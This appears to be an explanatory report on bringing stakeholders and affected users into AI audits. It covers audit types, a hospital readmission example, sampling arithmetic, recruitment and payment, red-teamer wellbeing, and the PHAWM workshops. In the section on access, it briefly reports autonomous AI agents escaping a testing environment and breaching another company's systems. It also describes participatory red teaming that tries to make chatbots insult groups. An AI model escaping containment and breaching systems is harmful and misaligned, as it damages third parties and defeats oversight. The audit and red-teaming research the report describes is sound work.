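# How stakeholder input and affected-user feedback are incorporated into AI system audits

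## What an AI audit is and who has a stake in it

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation running it, against claims, rules or expectations. The system might be a chatbot, a tool that ranks job applicants or a formula that scores patients. The standard might be a seller's claim that the tool treats men and women alike, a discrimination law or an unwritten expectation among patients. An auditor chooses the standard, gathers evidence about the system and states findings, which are conclusions that the evidence supports.

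Definitions of an audit differ in ways that matter to people outside the company. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) quotes the definition that IEEE, the engineers' professional body, uses for software: "an independent evaluation of conformance of software products and processes" to regulations, standards, plans and the like. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a newer definition from the book *Auditing AI*, by a group of scholars and practitioners called the Marquand House Collective, which describes an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to a system. The newer definition doesn't mention independence, but it adds expectations. Someone therefore has to say whose expectations count, and an auditor can't find that in the technical documentation.

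People use the word "audit" loosely. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey of the field for the Center for Democracy & Technology, complains that people often use auditing, impact assessment, red teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. Nearly two thirds of the documents proposed a method instead of applying one, and fewer than half used the term "auditor".

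The evidence on involving users and affected people also comes from work that isn't auditing in the strict accounting sense. Some of it comes from companies' reviews of their own products before release, and some from studies in which researchers watch users test a system. Both provide useful evidence of which problems users can spot, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone then fixes them.

### Benchmarks, red teaming and impact assessments

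A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. A model's score becomes part of an audit only when someone establishes what score the company claimed or the rules required, and checks that the test items resemble the real job. Red teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or behave harmfully. Bogen points out that the term covers two jobs that need different people. Discovering unforeseen harms requires a wide range of testers with few restrictions, while checking a known safeguard may work better with specialists and a set protocol. An impact assessment is a study of whom a system is likely to affect and how, often done before the system is built.

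All of these can be part of an audit. Raji and colleagues' framework, which is for a company checking its own product, puts a social impact assessment near the start and adversarial testing in the middle. The auditors then compare the results with the principles the company declared at the outset, and this comparison makes the exercise an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions. Verification confirms a specific claim, evaluation measures or analyses a system's properties, and an assessment may do either or both. The paper defines an audit as an assessment in which a qualified party works systematically from evidence to give other people assurance.

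A narrow metric gives a company something definite to fix. Bogen cites Gender Shades, a study that compared the error rates of commercial face-analysis systems across gender and skin tone. Its researchers credit that defined metric with pushing three large suppliers to shrink the gaps. But a narrow metric can't reveal a harm that nobody thought to measure, so Bogen warns against jumping to metrics too early.

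### Internal, commissioned and independent audits

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, call an audit first-party when the organisation's own staff carry it out, second-party when contractors do, and third-party when the auditor has no contract with the organisation. Plainer names for these are internal, commissioned and independent.

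Their survey of 152 people in the field included 56 who had worked on an audit. No internal auditor reported lacking access to data or to the technical side of the system, compared with 58% of commissioned and 50% of independent auditors. The groups were tiny (12, 16 and 11 people), so the percentages are rough, but the difference is in the expected direction. Independent auditors were freer to publish their results. Half said they could always do so, while 30% of internal and commissioned auditors could do so half the time or less.

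Internal audits can change a company's decisions. Amazon dropped a planned hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. But outsiders rarely see such reviews, and according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), they don't regard internal audits as credible or independent. Diakopoulos would call a product team's check of its own work "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit.

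The commissioned kind is the hardest to judge from its label. Bogen compares two audits of hiring software:

- The auditing firm ORCAA examined the video-interview assessments of a company called HireVue. HireVue put the report behind a legal agreement, and the report gave no account of how much the company had influenced its wording.
- Academic researchers examined the candidate-screening company pymetrics under a contract that they made public. The money went to their university as a research grant, before they delivered any results, and the company could not edit the findings except to protect proprietary information.

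The pymetrics terms are clearly better, but critics still objected, partly because, as Costanza-Chock and colleagues note, several pymetrics employees co-authored the published study. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models in partnership with the companies that build them, has warned against mistaking this work for meaningful oversight.

### A hospital score and what each group knows about it

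A hypothetical case helps distinguish the stakeholders. A software company sells hospitals a readmission score, a number from 0 to 100 that estimates how likely a patient is to return to the hospital within 30 days of going home. At one hospital, every patient who scores above 60 gets a home visit from a nurse, and everyone else gets a leaflet. The company claims the score is equally accurate for all groups of patients.

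The developers are the company's engineers, who know how they built the score. They trained it on the hospital's own records, so a "readmission" means a return to that hospital, and a patient who was readmitted elsewhere counts as a success. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, in this case the hospital. Its managers know why the cut-off is 60, which the engineers could not learn from the code. The hospital has enough nurses for forty visits a week, and a cut-off of 60 yields about forty names.

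A heart specialist, as a domain expert, can tell which readmissions a visit might have prevented and which the doctors had planned. The discharge nurses, as end users, know that on a busy Friday the score often appears after the patient has left, and that they leave the "lives alone" box at its default. Bogen describes a real case in which developers and social scientists conducted an open-ended study of an AI system as it entered hospital use. The study showed how much the system depended on nurses to interpret its recommendations and pass them on.

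Patients are the decision subjects, the people the system helps make decisions about. They know what happened after discharge. One man, for example, got worse but stayed in bed because he had no way to get to the hospital. He probably doesn't know that he had a score. His daughter took unpaid leave to look after him. She neither uses the system nor receives a score, but she bears some of its consequences. So do the staff at a nearby hospital, who treat the patients who went there instead.

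The auditor starts out knowing the least about the ward, but brings a method, some experience of how similar scores go wrong, and a reason to compare all these accounts.

In practice, audits draw on these groups unevenly. Developers had a significant role in 46.6% of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, domain experts in 44.8% and end users in 39.7%. The review sorts participants into ten categories, with none specifically for decision subjects, although some may be counted under "miscellaneous". The reviewers chose documents about how systems fit together, so these figures may not apply to every kind of audit.

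### From choosing participants to repeating the audit

Authors divide audits into different stages, but most audits have to choose participants and decide how much say they get, set the scope, gather and judge evidence, report the findings, correct the system and eventually repeat the process. Raji and colleagues name five stages: scoping, mapping who and what is involved, collecting documents, testing, and reflection, which produces a repair plan and a summary report. They cover participants under scoping, where they call it essential to include independent domain experts and marginalised groups because people who build a system can't always see their own assumptions.

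Other plans start from the company's documents. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes first understanding the organisation through sources such as strategic plans, board materials and regulatory filings, then ranking risks by likelihood and impact. That is sensible for an internal team, but for the readmission score it would probably produce a list of risks that leaves out the man who stayed in bed.

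At each stage of the hospital audit the groups see something different:

| Stage | Software company and hospital managers | Auditor | Doctors and nurses | Patients and carers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing participants | Offer their data team and a ward manager | Asks who feels the effects without using the score | Want someone from the weekend shift | Mostly unaware that a score exists |
| Scoping | Propose testing the claim of equal accuracy | Asks whether "readmission" is the right thing to predict | Ask whether visits go to patients who benefit | Ask why a neighbour got a visit and they did not |
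| Gathering evidence | Hold the code, training records and logs | Tests the score by age, income and district | Can show how they enter data and when they ignore the score | Can describe illness that no record contains |
| Judging | Point to overall accuracy | Weighs test results against interviews | Know which errors are medically dangerous | Know what a missed visit cost them |
| Reporting | Worry about trade secrets and lawsuits | Wants the limits of the evidence in print | Need to know what to do differently on Monday | Need plain words, and to learn whether it affected them |
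| Correcting | Can retrain the score or move the cut-off | Can recommend changes, seldom compel them | Can tell whether the fix works on the ward | Gain or lose visits |
| Repeating | Know when a new version is due | Needs to hear what has changed | Notice new forms and new habits | Notice when an old problem returns |

Errors in scoping do the most damage. Suppose 100 patients from an outlying district go home, and 20 of them fall seriously ill again within 30 days. Eight return to the hospital, and the other 12 go somewhere nearer or don't seek care. The records show 8 readmissions and the score predicts about 8, so an auditor with all the code would find the prediction accurate. In the district next to the hospital, 20 of every 100 patients also fall ill again, but 18 of them return. Scores there are more than twice as high, so the nurses go there. An experienced auditor might well question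 the definition of "readmission", and insurance claims could reveal visits to other hospitals, but neither would reveal the people who never sought care.

HASTAC's review of *Auditing AI* (2026) describes the book's example of LYFT, short for Life Years from Transplant, a scoring system for deciding who should come first for a donated kidney. Auditors asked which predictors it used and who had picked them, and measured differences by age, gender, geography and race. People then argued about who deserves the chance to live longer, a question that measuring the system's accuracy can't settle.

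Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour changes. They want findings to come with stated conditions and to expire when those conditions no longer hold.

### Access, interest and harm

The central difficulty is that the people with the most access to a system often have an interest in the result, while the people it harms often have no access and no technical training. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with what they audit. Brundage and colleagues write that companies have insider knowledge but also a conflict of interest, while third parties without that conflict often can't see enough to assess the risk. They propose giving independent experts deep, secure access to non-public information.

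That is hard to get even after a serious incident. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, in which three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine seven questions fixed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

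How much an auditor gains from seeing a model's internals depends on what the audit is checking. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the model's internals they could see. Queries and computing power mattered more than a view of the internals for estimating the gap in average predictions between two groups of people. The view of the internals was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another. The fairness test used 1,650 small classifiers and synthetic data with five input features, so we can only guess how well its result carries over to a hospital. If it does, an outsider with enough queries could check whether scores run lower in one district than another without seeing the code, provided the developer returns the model's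 real responses.

Auditors can't learn about the patients who stayed in bed from more records or more code. Somebody has to ask those patients, and auditors often can't or don't. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 15 of 43 auditors lacked access to people who had dealt or would deal with the system, and 18 lacked access to reports of harm after release. Of 46 auditors, 19 called it critical to involve those most at risk, yet only two linked to documentation showing they had done so. Client confidentiality may explain part of that gap, but the survey results can't confirm it.

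Auditors also have little power over what happens after an audit. Four in five had recommended changes that the organisation never made, and 28 of 43 had no commitment from the organisation to deal with the problems they found within a set time.

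## Choosing participants and deciding how much say they have

Auditors need to identify who might be affected before they can interview people like the patient who stayed in bed. One way is to follow a single case through the system and list everyone involved or affected. For the readmission score, that list includes the nurses, the patient, his daughter and the staff of the other hospital. The auditor notes what each of them knows, what they could lose and whether anyone already represents them.

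Auditors usually identify more stakeholders than their budget allows them to involve. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), a set of requirements for checking how reliably a system works when conditions change, includes a step in which the auditor decides which stakeholders need more involvement, when, and how much, with particular attention to failures that would hurt some people more than others. For example, a missed home visit is a more serious problem for a patient without a car than for one with a car. The requirements also include bringing in the right expertise before the plan is final, because problems are harder to address once testing has begun.

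Who should take part depends on what the auditor is examining. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) studied a municipality's algorithm register, which publishes information about the algorithms it uses, together with a municipal system called Avola. The study included municipal staff, the municipal ombudsman and civil society organisations because they knew how public services govern algorithms and how the systems affect citizens. It left out Avola's developers because its main focus was the register. The paper states these reasons, so readers can dispute them. An audit of Avola's own decisions would need to include the developers, and probably some residents too, since an ombudsman hears mainly from people who complain.

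### Whom to sample, and how many

Some projects sample the people most likely to be harmed, some sample users, and some draw a random sample of the public, balanced to match its demographics. In *Participatory AI?*, Young (2025) prefers to start with the people most at risk. A random sample is arguably more representative of the public, but Young warns that it may dilute the concerns of those most affected with the opinions of people who have little at stake.

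When the aim is to find out whether a harm exists at all, the arithmetic supports Young's position. Suppose a harm occurs in 5% of trials by members of a group that makes up 2% of users, and never occurs for anyone else. One trial by a randomly chosen tester then has a 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 chance of revealing it. If 100 random testers make one trial each, the chance that at least one of them sees the harm is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If 20 testers from the group make one trial each, the chance is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The auditor would need about 1,025 random testers to match that.

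A 36% chance of missing the harm is still high. Raising the chance of detection to 95% takes 59 trials by group members, so three trials from each of the same 20 people would be enough if the trials are independent. But if the harm always affects the same few people, such as those with a particular kind of surname, repeating the test with the others won't help detect it.

The auditor also has to guess which group is affected, because 20 testers from the wrong one would never see this harm. If there are five plausible groups and the auditor can afford 100 testers, recruiting 20 from each keeps the chance of finding the harm at 64%, as long as the affected group is among the five. A random sample is still better for estimating how common a problem is among all users, which a sample from one group can't show.

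Belonging to a group doesn't guarantee that a tester will recognise the harm, either. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes workshops in which educators in Hawai'i examined AI output for bias. Most found an example about pineapple picking offensive, but some saw no bias in it. The researchers point to differences in cultural expertise, for example between Native Hawaiian or long-settled educators and recent arrivals from the mainland. If group members in the example above recognised the harm only half the time they encountered it, the 64% would fall to about 40%. So it makes sense to recruit by experience as well as identity, for instance by asking how long a teacher has worked in the islands.

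Auditors can test whether belonging to an affected group changes what participants find. In *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming method for language models, members of a demographic group carry out half of the attacks on that group, and outsiders carry out the other half as a control. Most participatory audits have no comparable control. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), 16 queer AI practitioners examined four invented cases modelled on real systems. The researchers recruited all 16 at a single conference and acknowledge that queer AI practitioners don't fully represent queer communities. They didn't run an ordinary audit of the same cases, so they can't show that the group found anything a technical team would have missed.

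### Finding people and persuading them

Once auditors know whom to look for, they usually recruit through an organisation those people already trust. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined how 37 AI projects found their participants. Most recruitment went through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups. Other projects used personal networks, social media and advertising, or events, and several did not report their method.

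Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, found the same reliance on existing relationships when they interviewed 18 people who run participatory projects. The interviewees typically gave priority to a system's intended users, such as the medical professionals who would use a diagnostic tool, and often had more trouble reaching people the system affects indirectly.

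A partner organisation mostly recruits people it already knows. For the hospital audit, a heart charity would probably recruit patients who are well enough to attend its meetings. A meals service or a district nurse is more likely to reach the man with no transport. That is a reason to use more than one partner, including at least one that visits people at home.

Recruiting strangers is slow. One researcher interviewed by Kim and colleagues described a colleague who emailed dozens of local nonprofits without getting a single collaboration. Another said that an offer of money from an unfamiliar organisation can seem like "weird marketing research", and that people may refuse because they distrust the university asking, sometimes with good reason. The interviewees had more success when they showed earlier projects, mentioned payment early and explained what that particular group could contribute.

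An open call reaches people outside the organisers' networks. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise with the US standards agency NIST in which any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol. The 457 participants tried to make language models give harmful meal advice, bungle travel plans and reveal film spoilers. The organisers then selected testers for a follow-up event from the 30 highest scorers. Selecting by score is a sensible way to find people who are good at breaking models, but a poor way to find people whom the models harm, because scores have little to do with what a person has to lose. The calls also went out to AI researchers, security professionals and lawyers, among others, so the participants may not have been representative of the country.

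Companies often recruit audit participants through crowdsourcing platforms, where large numbers of people do small tasks for pay. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports interviews with 12 practitioners at nine companies who had all tried involving users in audits. One team asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to flag offensive sentences and found many that its language models had classified as harmless. Platforms are quick and cover many languages, but a team must first work out whom it needs. Another team listed the combinations of identity that might matter for image search and was overwhelmed by how many there were. Six of the 12 practitioners relied heavily on personal networks or previous users. One of them worked at a US company with few Asian employees, which struggled to find Japanese and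 Korean users to judge possibly offensive labels for the sea between their countries.

### Paying and protecting them

All 12 practitioners said they paid their testers. Paying for a fixed task is easy, but several didn't know whether to pay for time, conversation or ideas when the testing was open-ended, which is the kind that tends to produce surprises. One team discussed rewarding users who gave plenty of good feedback, but dropped the plan because nobody could define "plenty" or "good". Another used stars and a leaderboard. An hourly rate seems the safest choice for an audit. Payment per problem encourages trivial reports and leaves testers unpaid when they look carefully and find nothing, even though that result is also useful evidence.

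Partner organisations also need funding. One researcher interviewed by Kim and colleagues argued that a project should pay the participants, the organisation's staff and the organisation itself for coordinating everyone. If an audit budget covers only gift vouchers for participants, the partner organisation has to cover its own staff and coordination costs.

Some testing can psychologically harm the people who do it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that researchers had little direct evidence on these effects and had to draw on studies of content moderators, who review other people's violent or abusive posts. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that red-teamers, unlike moderators, have to imagine the harmful content, role-play with the model and help produce it.

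In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how red-teaming affected 20 people in South Korea who had attended universities outside Seoul, a group that employers and others often look down on. One reason to recruit such testers is that, in earlier research the paper cites, members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. But the task required each tester to spend 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot insult people like themselves.

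The precautions were thorough:

- The advertisement, posted on two online community platforms, warned of offensive content about educational background. It attracted 117 people.
- Applicants completed a trauma questionnaire. The researchers turned away seven who showed warning signs, and gave them information about counselling.
- Participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, which works out at $15 to $19 an hour. They could stop at any point and keep the full amount.
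- Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for distress. After the task came a breathing exercise, a debriefing and a week's access to free counselling contacts.

Distress, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, still rose sharply. The average increase was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which counts as a large effect. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less highly of their group's standing, while their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Nobody reported lasting distress.

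The study had no comparison group, so part of the rise could come from doing any demanding task for 45 minutes. But tiredness alone would not obviously make people think worse of their group while leaving their view of themselves intact, so the content probably mattered. Participants had mixed feelings. Fourteen wanted more time, and the researchers report that the role gave people a sense of agency. The practical lesson for auditors is to keep sessions short, let people stop without losing money, and avoid asking them to generate abuse when they could judge existing examples. Screening may also exclude the people a system has hurt most, because they may be the least safe to recruit. Interviewing them about their experience, or hearing from a representative they choose, may be a better way to include their views.

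### From being consulted to leading the audit

A well-paid and well-protected participant may still have no influence. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, distinguish four levels of participation, which they call consult, include, collaborate and own. They devised these for the design of AI systems, but the levels carry over to audits. In the hospital case they would look roughly like this:

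- If the auditor consults patients, they answer a survey about missed visits, and the auditor decides what to do with the answers.
- If the auditor includes them, they discuss options that somebody else has prepared, such as three possible definitions of "readmission".
- If the auditor collaborates with them, they help to write the definitions and design the tests, and share in choosing between them.
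- If patients own the audit, they decide its questions and procedure and what to conclude. The auditor works for them.

How much say participants have depends on whether they can make decisions that the auditor or the company dislikes. The length and friendliness of meetings matter little.

Delgado and colleagues applied the scheme to 80 research papers about participatory AI projects and found mostly consultation. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80. Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose in eight projects, and they could not decide against using AI in any of the 80. Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys and interviews, 57 engaged participants only once. The researchers had set out to make these projects participatory and published the results, so ordinary commercial work probably involves less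 participation.

The people who ran such projects knew this, and some felt guilty about it. In 12 interviews, they blamed deadlines, funding and managers' targets. One admitted that "participatory" could mean two hours of somebody's time, but argued that this was still better than nothing. That is a fair defence if the two hours come early enough to change the plan, but a much weaker one if the auditor has already decided what to measure.

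There are reasons to be careful about giving participants ownership of an audit, and Delgado and colleagues do not claim that every project should aim for it. Patients who lead an audit still need the hospital's records and someone who can analyse them. Practitioners in the 12-person industry study discussed a "user-led" design in which users would pick the testers and set the method, while the company could see only the results. One liked it because a company-led audit looks for mistakes in a product and leaves no room for users who think the product shouldn't exist. Another worried that louder groups would further marginalise quieter ones. A workable compromise for the hospital might give patients the deciding vote on which harms to examine, doctors the deciding vote on which errors are medically dangerous, and the auditor control of the statistics.

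### Who takes part in practice

Official advice on participation is far more ambitious than what companies do. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments and civil society groups, and identified five benefits they expect from involving stakeholders. Twenty-six of the organisations expected it to shift decision-making power towards affected communities, and the same number expected a better understanding of the setting in which a system operates. Twenty-two hoped to anticipate risks better, 16 to increase public understanding and trust, and 15 to allow public scrutiny and monitoring.

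The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners about systems they had worked on, and interviewed ten of them:

| Group | Share who said the system affects the group | Share who involved the group |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who are not users | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

Of the 130 practitioners sampled, about 42 knew of affected non-users and about 14 involved any. Even if all 14 were among the 42, two thirds of those who knew of such people left them out. By comparison, 58% involved typical end users and 23% involved domain experts. Practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it.

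The reasons for involving stakeholders were mostly commercial. Respondents wanted to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) and make the product easier to use (48%), and 28% mentioned legal requirements. Only 11% wanted to give a say to the people the system affects. The most common methods were prototype and usability tests, which take place after the team has made the main decisions. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives together with its users or with affected non-users.

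The survey covers development in general, not just audits. Ninety-nine of the 130 respondents came from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole industry. But the gap is wide, and a much larger body of research points the same way.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. Before 2022, practitioners said that involving end users was important but seldom did it. Since 2023, studies have described companies that bring users into testing, auditing and red teaming, and some that feed users' incident reports into formal audits. Users are still largely involved indirectly, through user researchers or customer-service staff who pass on what users say, and typically only after the team has finished the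 core features.

The three outside groups that appear most often in these studies are end users, domain experts and data annotators, the workers who label the examples models learn from. Much like the review by Davis and colleagues, these studies don't treat decision subjects who never use the system as a separate group. Each of the three groups faces different obstacles. Domain experts are expensive and short of time, and in healthcare, privacy rules limit what developers can show them. Companies that want to reach marginalised users often can't because of restrictions on collecting the demographic data that would identify them. Annotators may notice a biased instruction but have no way to report it.

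The literature itself has gaps. Of the 161 studies, 130 included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia. Most of the studies relied on interviews, so they record what practitioners say they do. Practitioners who agree to talk about responsible AI are also probably more enthusiastic about it than their colleagues.

### The charge of token participation

Some critics think that more participation of this kind could make things worse. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make its decisions look legitimate. Their first complaint is that people already do unpaid work to improve AI systems, often without knowing it, when they solve an image puzzle to log in to a website or work around a system's errors. Their second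 is that participants may have little power. In city planning, for example, some authorities require public workshops before they grant a permit, but the experts who run them may ignore what people say.

Both complaints apply to audits. A patient who spends an evening describing missed visits gives the software company product research it would otherwise have to buy. The company can then say it consulted patients, whatever it does with their answers. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) see the same danger of co-optation, but they also think participation can empower people and suggest asking who mainly benefits from it.

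Sloane and colleagues want participants to give consent, be able to opt out and be paid. They also want consultations designed for the particular setting, and lasting partnerships if an organisation claims to be pursuing justice. Payment addresses the complaint about labour fairly well but does nothing about power, since a paid panel can lend false legitimacy as easily as an unpaid one.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) also tries to address power. It proposes a "Participation Ledger" that records how a project recruited people, what they consented to, what they earned and which changes followed from what they said. For example, if residents complain that an image generator for city planning leaves out wheelchair-accessible paths, the developers log the complaint, fix the fault and turn the complaint into a test that they run on every later version.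 If a later version fails, a community representative can use a "capability voucher" to pause that function until the developers repair it.

Mushkani looked for this kind of information in the documents of four urban AI projects. Three stated how they had recruited people, but only one stated the terms of payment, and none fully documented which contributions led to which changes. The projects were seriously committed to participation, so their poor record-keeping is not a sign of bad faith, but it means that an outsider could not tell a sincere project from a token one by reading its documents.

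Nobody has yet tested the ledger over a long period in a working public service. Mushkani concedes that organisations might fill in the fields for show, and that a detailed record could expose participants or help someone punish dissent. The power to pause a function exists only if the organisation running the system agrees to it in a contract or in its own release rules. This agreement is the hardest part to obtain and the most informative. A hospital that let a patients' panel suspend the readmission score would be taking a risk, and would have a strong reason to find out what the panel thought before the score went wrong.

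## Setting the audit's questions and measures with affected people

A patients' panel with the power to suspend the readmission score would first have to say what the score must do to pass. A complaint such as "Nobody came to see me" is a good reason to investigate, but an auditor can't test a system against it. The panel and the auditor have to turn the complaint into a criterion that states what the auditor will measure and which results are acceptable.

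The auditor starts by describing the system in words that patients can follow, including awkward details, such as that a "readmission" means a return to this hospital only. Patients then list harms, such as the man who stayed in bed never getting a visit, and benefits, such as a visiting nurse noticing that a patient was taking the wrong tablets. Next they rank the list, because the budget won't cover everything on it. Suppose they rank missed visits in the outlying district first.

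A low average score in a district could mean good health or bad transport. A better measure is the share of people who had a nurse's visit among everyone who fell seriously ill again within 30 days, treated or not. The auditor can't calculate this from the hospital's records and has to telephone former patients. Suppose the calls find 20 such people in each district. Nurses had visited 12 of the 20 near the hospital (60%) and 3 of the 20 further out (15%), a gap of 45 percentage points. Some visits will have prevented an illness and so removed the patient from the count, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

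The panel also needs a threshold. It might decide that a gap of more than 10 points is unacceptable. That is a judgement about fairness, but statistics determine how large a sample is needed to check it. With only 20 ill people in each district, chance alone could move the measured gap by about 30 points either way. A measured gap of 45 points is still a clear fail, but if the calls had found no gap, the true gap could have been as large as 30 points. A sample this small can therefore show that the score fails but not that it passes. Measuring the gap to within 10 points takes about 192 ill people per district, which means telephoning about 960 discharged patients in each if one in five falls ill again. Measuring it to within 20 points means telephoning about 240 per district.

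The panel should hear the drawbacks of a strict threshold before choosing one. It should also decide in advance whether an uncertain result counts as a pass, because once the results are in, everyone will know which answer suits them.

### The PHAWM workshops on SPARRA and SAM

The fullest attempt to work through these steps with the public is PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies), a project of seven British universities that began in 2024. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of co-design workshops, in which participants helped design the tools and procedures for an audit. The 17 participants were patient representatives, teachers and parents without AI expertise, according to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy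 AI applications* (2026). Each was either a potential user of one of two systems or someone its decisions might affect.

One system was SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), which estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission within the next year. The Scottish health service calculates it every month for about 80% of people living in Scotland, according to *PHAWM*, a page by the project's funder, Responsible AI UK. The other was the School Attachment Monitor (SAM), a prototype that analyses recordings of children aged five to nine completing a story task. It is meant to help child psychologists and psychiatrists understand a child's bond with their caregivers. SAM is harder to audit because, as Responsible AI UK notes, experts don't agree on the right answers for its data. An auditor can compare SPARRA's predictions with later admissions, but has no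 equally reliable record of a child's attachment.

Participants had to identify each system's impacts, work out how to measure them and suggest what an audit tool should do. They found identifying impacts fairly easy. They raised some concerns that the developers seemed not to have considered, and some that were missing from the published lists of AI risks and harms that auditors often work from.

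Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) give more detail on SPARRA in an earlier paper from the project, *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy*. They describe three two-hour workshops in late 2024 with 12 people aged 20 to 74, whom they chose from 96 applicants with diversity in mind and paid £40 a session. Participants charted who SPARRA would affect and whether the effects would be good or bad. The facilitators condensed the bad effects into seven harms, and the ten people who returned for the second workshop rated each for likelihood and impact. Six harms received similar ratings, and the seventh, that inaccurate scores for "patients with low resource access" could delay their diagnoses, ranked clearly first.

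Close ratings make it hard for the auditor to decide how many harms to measure. In this case the group worked on measures for the top harm only. More discussion might have separated the ratings of the other six. *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) recommends audit tools that help people deliberate, alone and in groups, and reason about trade-offs.

The available detail on the other impacts comes from a less reliable source, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, which is a software vendor's summary of the 2026 paper. It lists a worry that outsiders would exploit SPARRA's data. For SAM, it reports that teachers and parents feared that a label would stigmatise families and that professionals would rely on a result without knowing the child's circumstances. A test of SAM's accuracy wouldn't address the second fear, because it is about how people use the output.

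### Trouble with measures

Participants found choosing measures daunting. The SPARRA group wanted to use income or employment status to identify patients with low resource access, but the data underlying SPARRA include neither. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues conclude that an audit may have to ask developers to collect more data, though patients might reasonably object to telling a hospital their income.

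The measures that participants proposed were mostly simple. One was parity, meaning that the average SPARRA score should be the same for patients with low resource access as for everyone else. This measure could reward the error participants were worried about. Suppose 30% of the poorer patients will need emergency admission, against 20% of the others. If SPARRA gives both groups an average score of 20%, it passes the parity test while underrating the poorer patients by 10 points, whereas the correct averages of 30% and 20% would fail. A better test compares predictions with outcomes within each group. It would flag a group of 100 patients with an average score of 20% if 30 of them were admitted.

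An auditor can fix a mistake like that while keeping the participants' question. They had chosen the right harm to measure, and a statistician could help them correct the formula. But the corrected measure would still count only recorded admissions, so, like the readmission score, it would miss poorer patients who fall ill and never reach a hospital.

The University of Glasgow reports that participants responded well to step-by-step prompts and to examples of how other people had used measures. In the SPARRA workshops, they also asked for detailed definitions, simple charts of the results and an existing list of harms to start from. Starting with a list could make lay auditors less likely to look beyond the experts' categories, so a sensible compromise would be to let people write down their own concerns before giving them the list. Participants liked the prompts, but better evidence would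 be an improvement in their measures, such as fewer people choosing a test that an inaccurate score could pass.

### Benefits and a third verdict

The researchers had planned to focus on risks and harms, but participants wanted to record benefits too. If an audit of SPARRA recorded only the people with misleading scores, the auditors could recommend switching it off without counting the patients whose doctors stepped in early because of it.

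The project's method now covers both good and bad effects. In *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson replace "harm" with "event", partly because people disagree about what is harmful. An event is something the AI application triggers that may affect somebody. Participants judge how likely it is, how large its effect would be and whether that effect would be good or bad.

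Participants also felt constrained by having to mark each aspect of a system as a pass or a fail, and suggested a third verdict. The University of Glasgow describes it as an option for impacts that don't fit either category. OwnYourAI calls it "Conditional" and says it is for cases with insufficient evidence. An audit should distinguish between these two meanings. If SAM gets one child help and leads a school to stigmatise another child's family, the result is mixed, and may stay mixed even with more data. But nobody will know whether SPARRA underrates people on low incomes until somebody collects the data.

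An organisation can also use a third verdict for results it would rather not call failures. One safeguard is to require a reason for each use and, when evidence is missing, a deadline for the organisation to supply it.

### The public workbench

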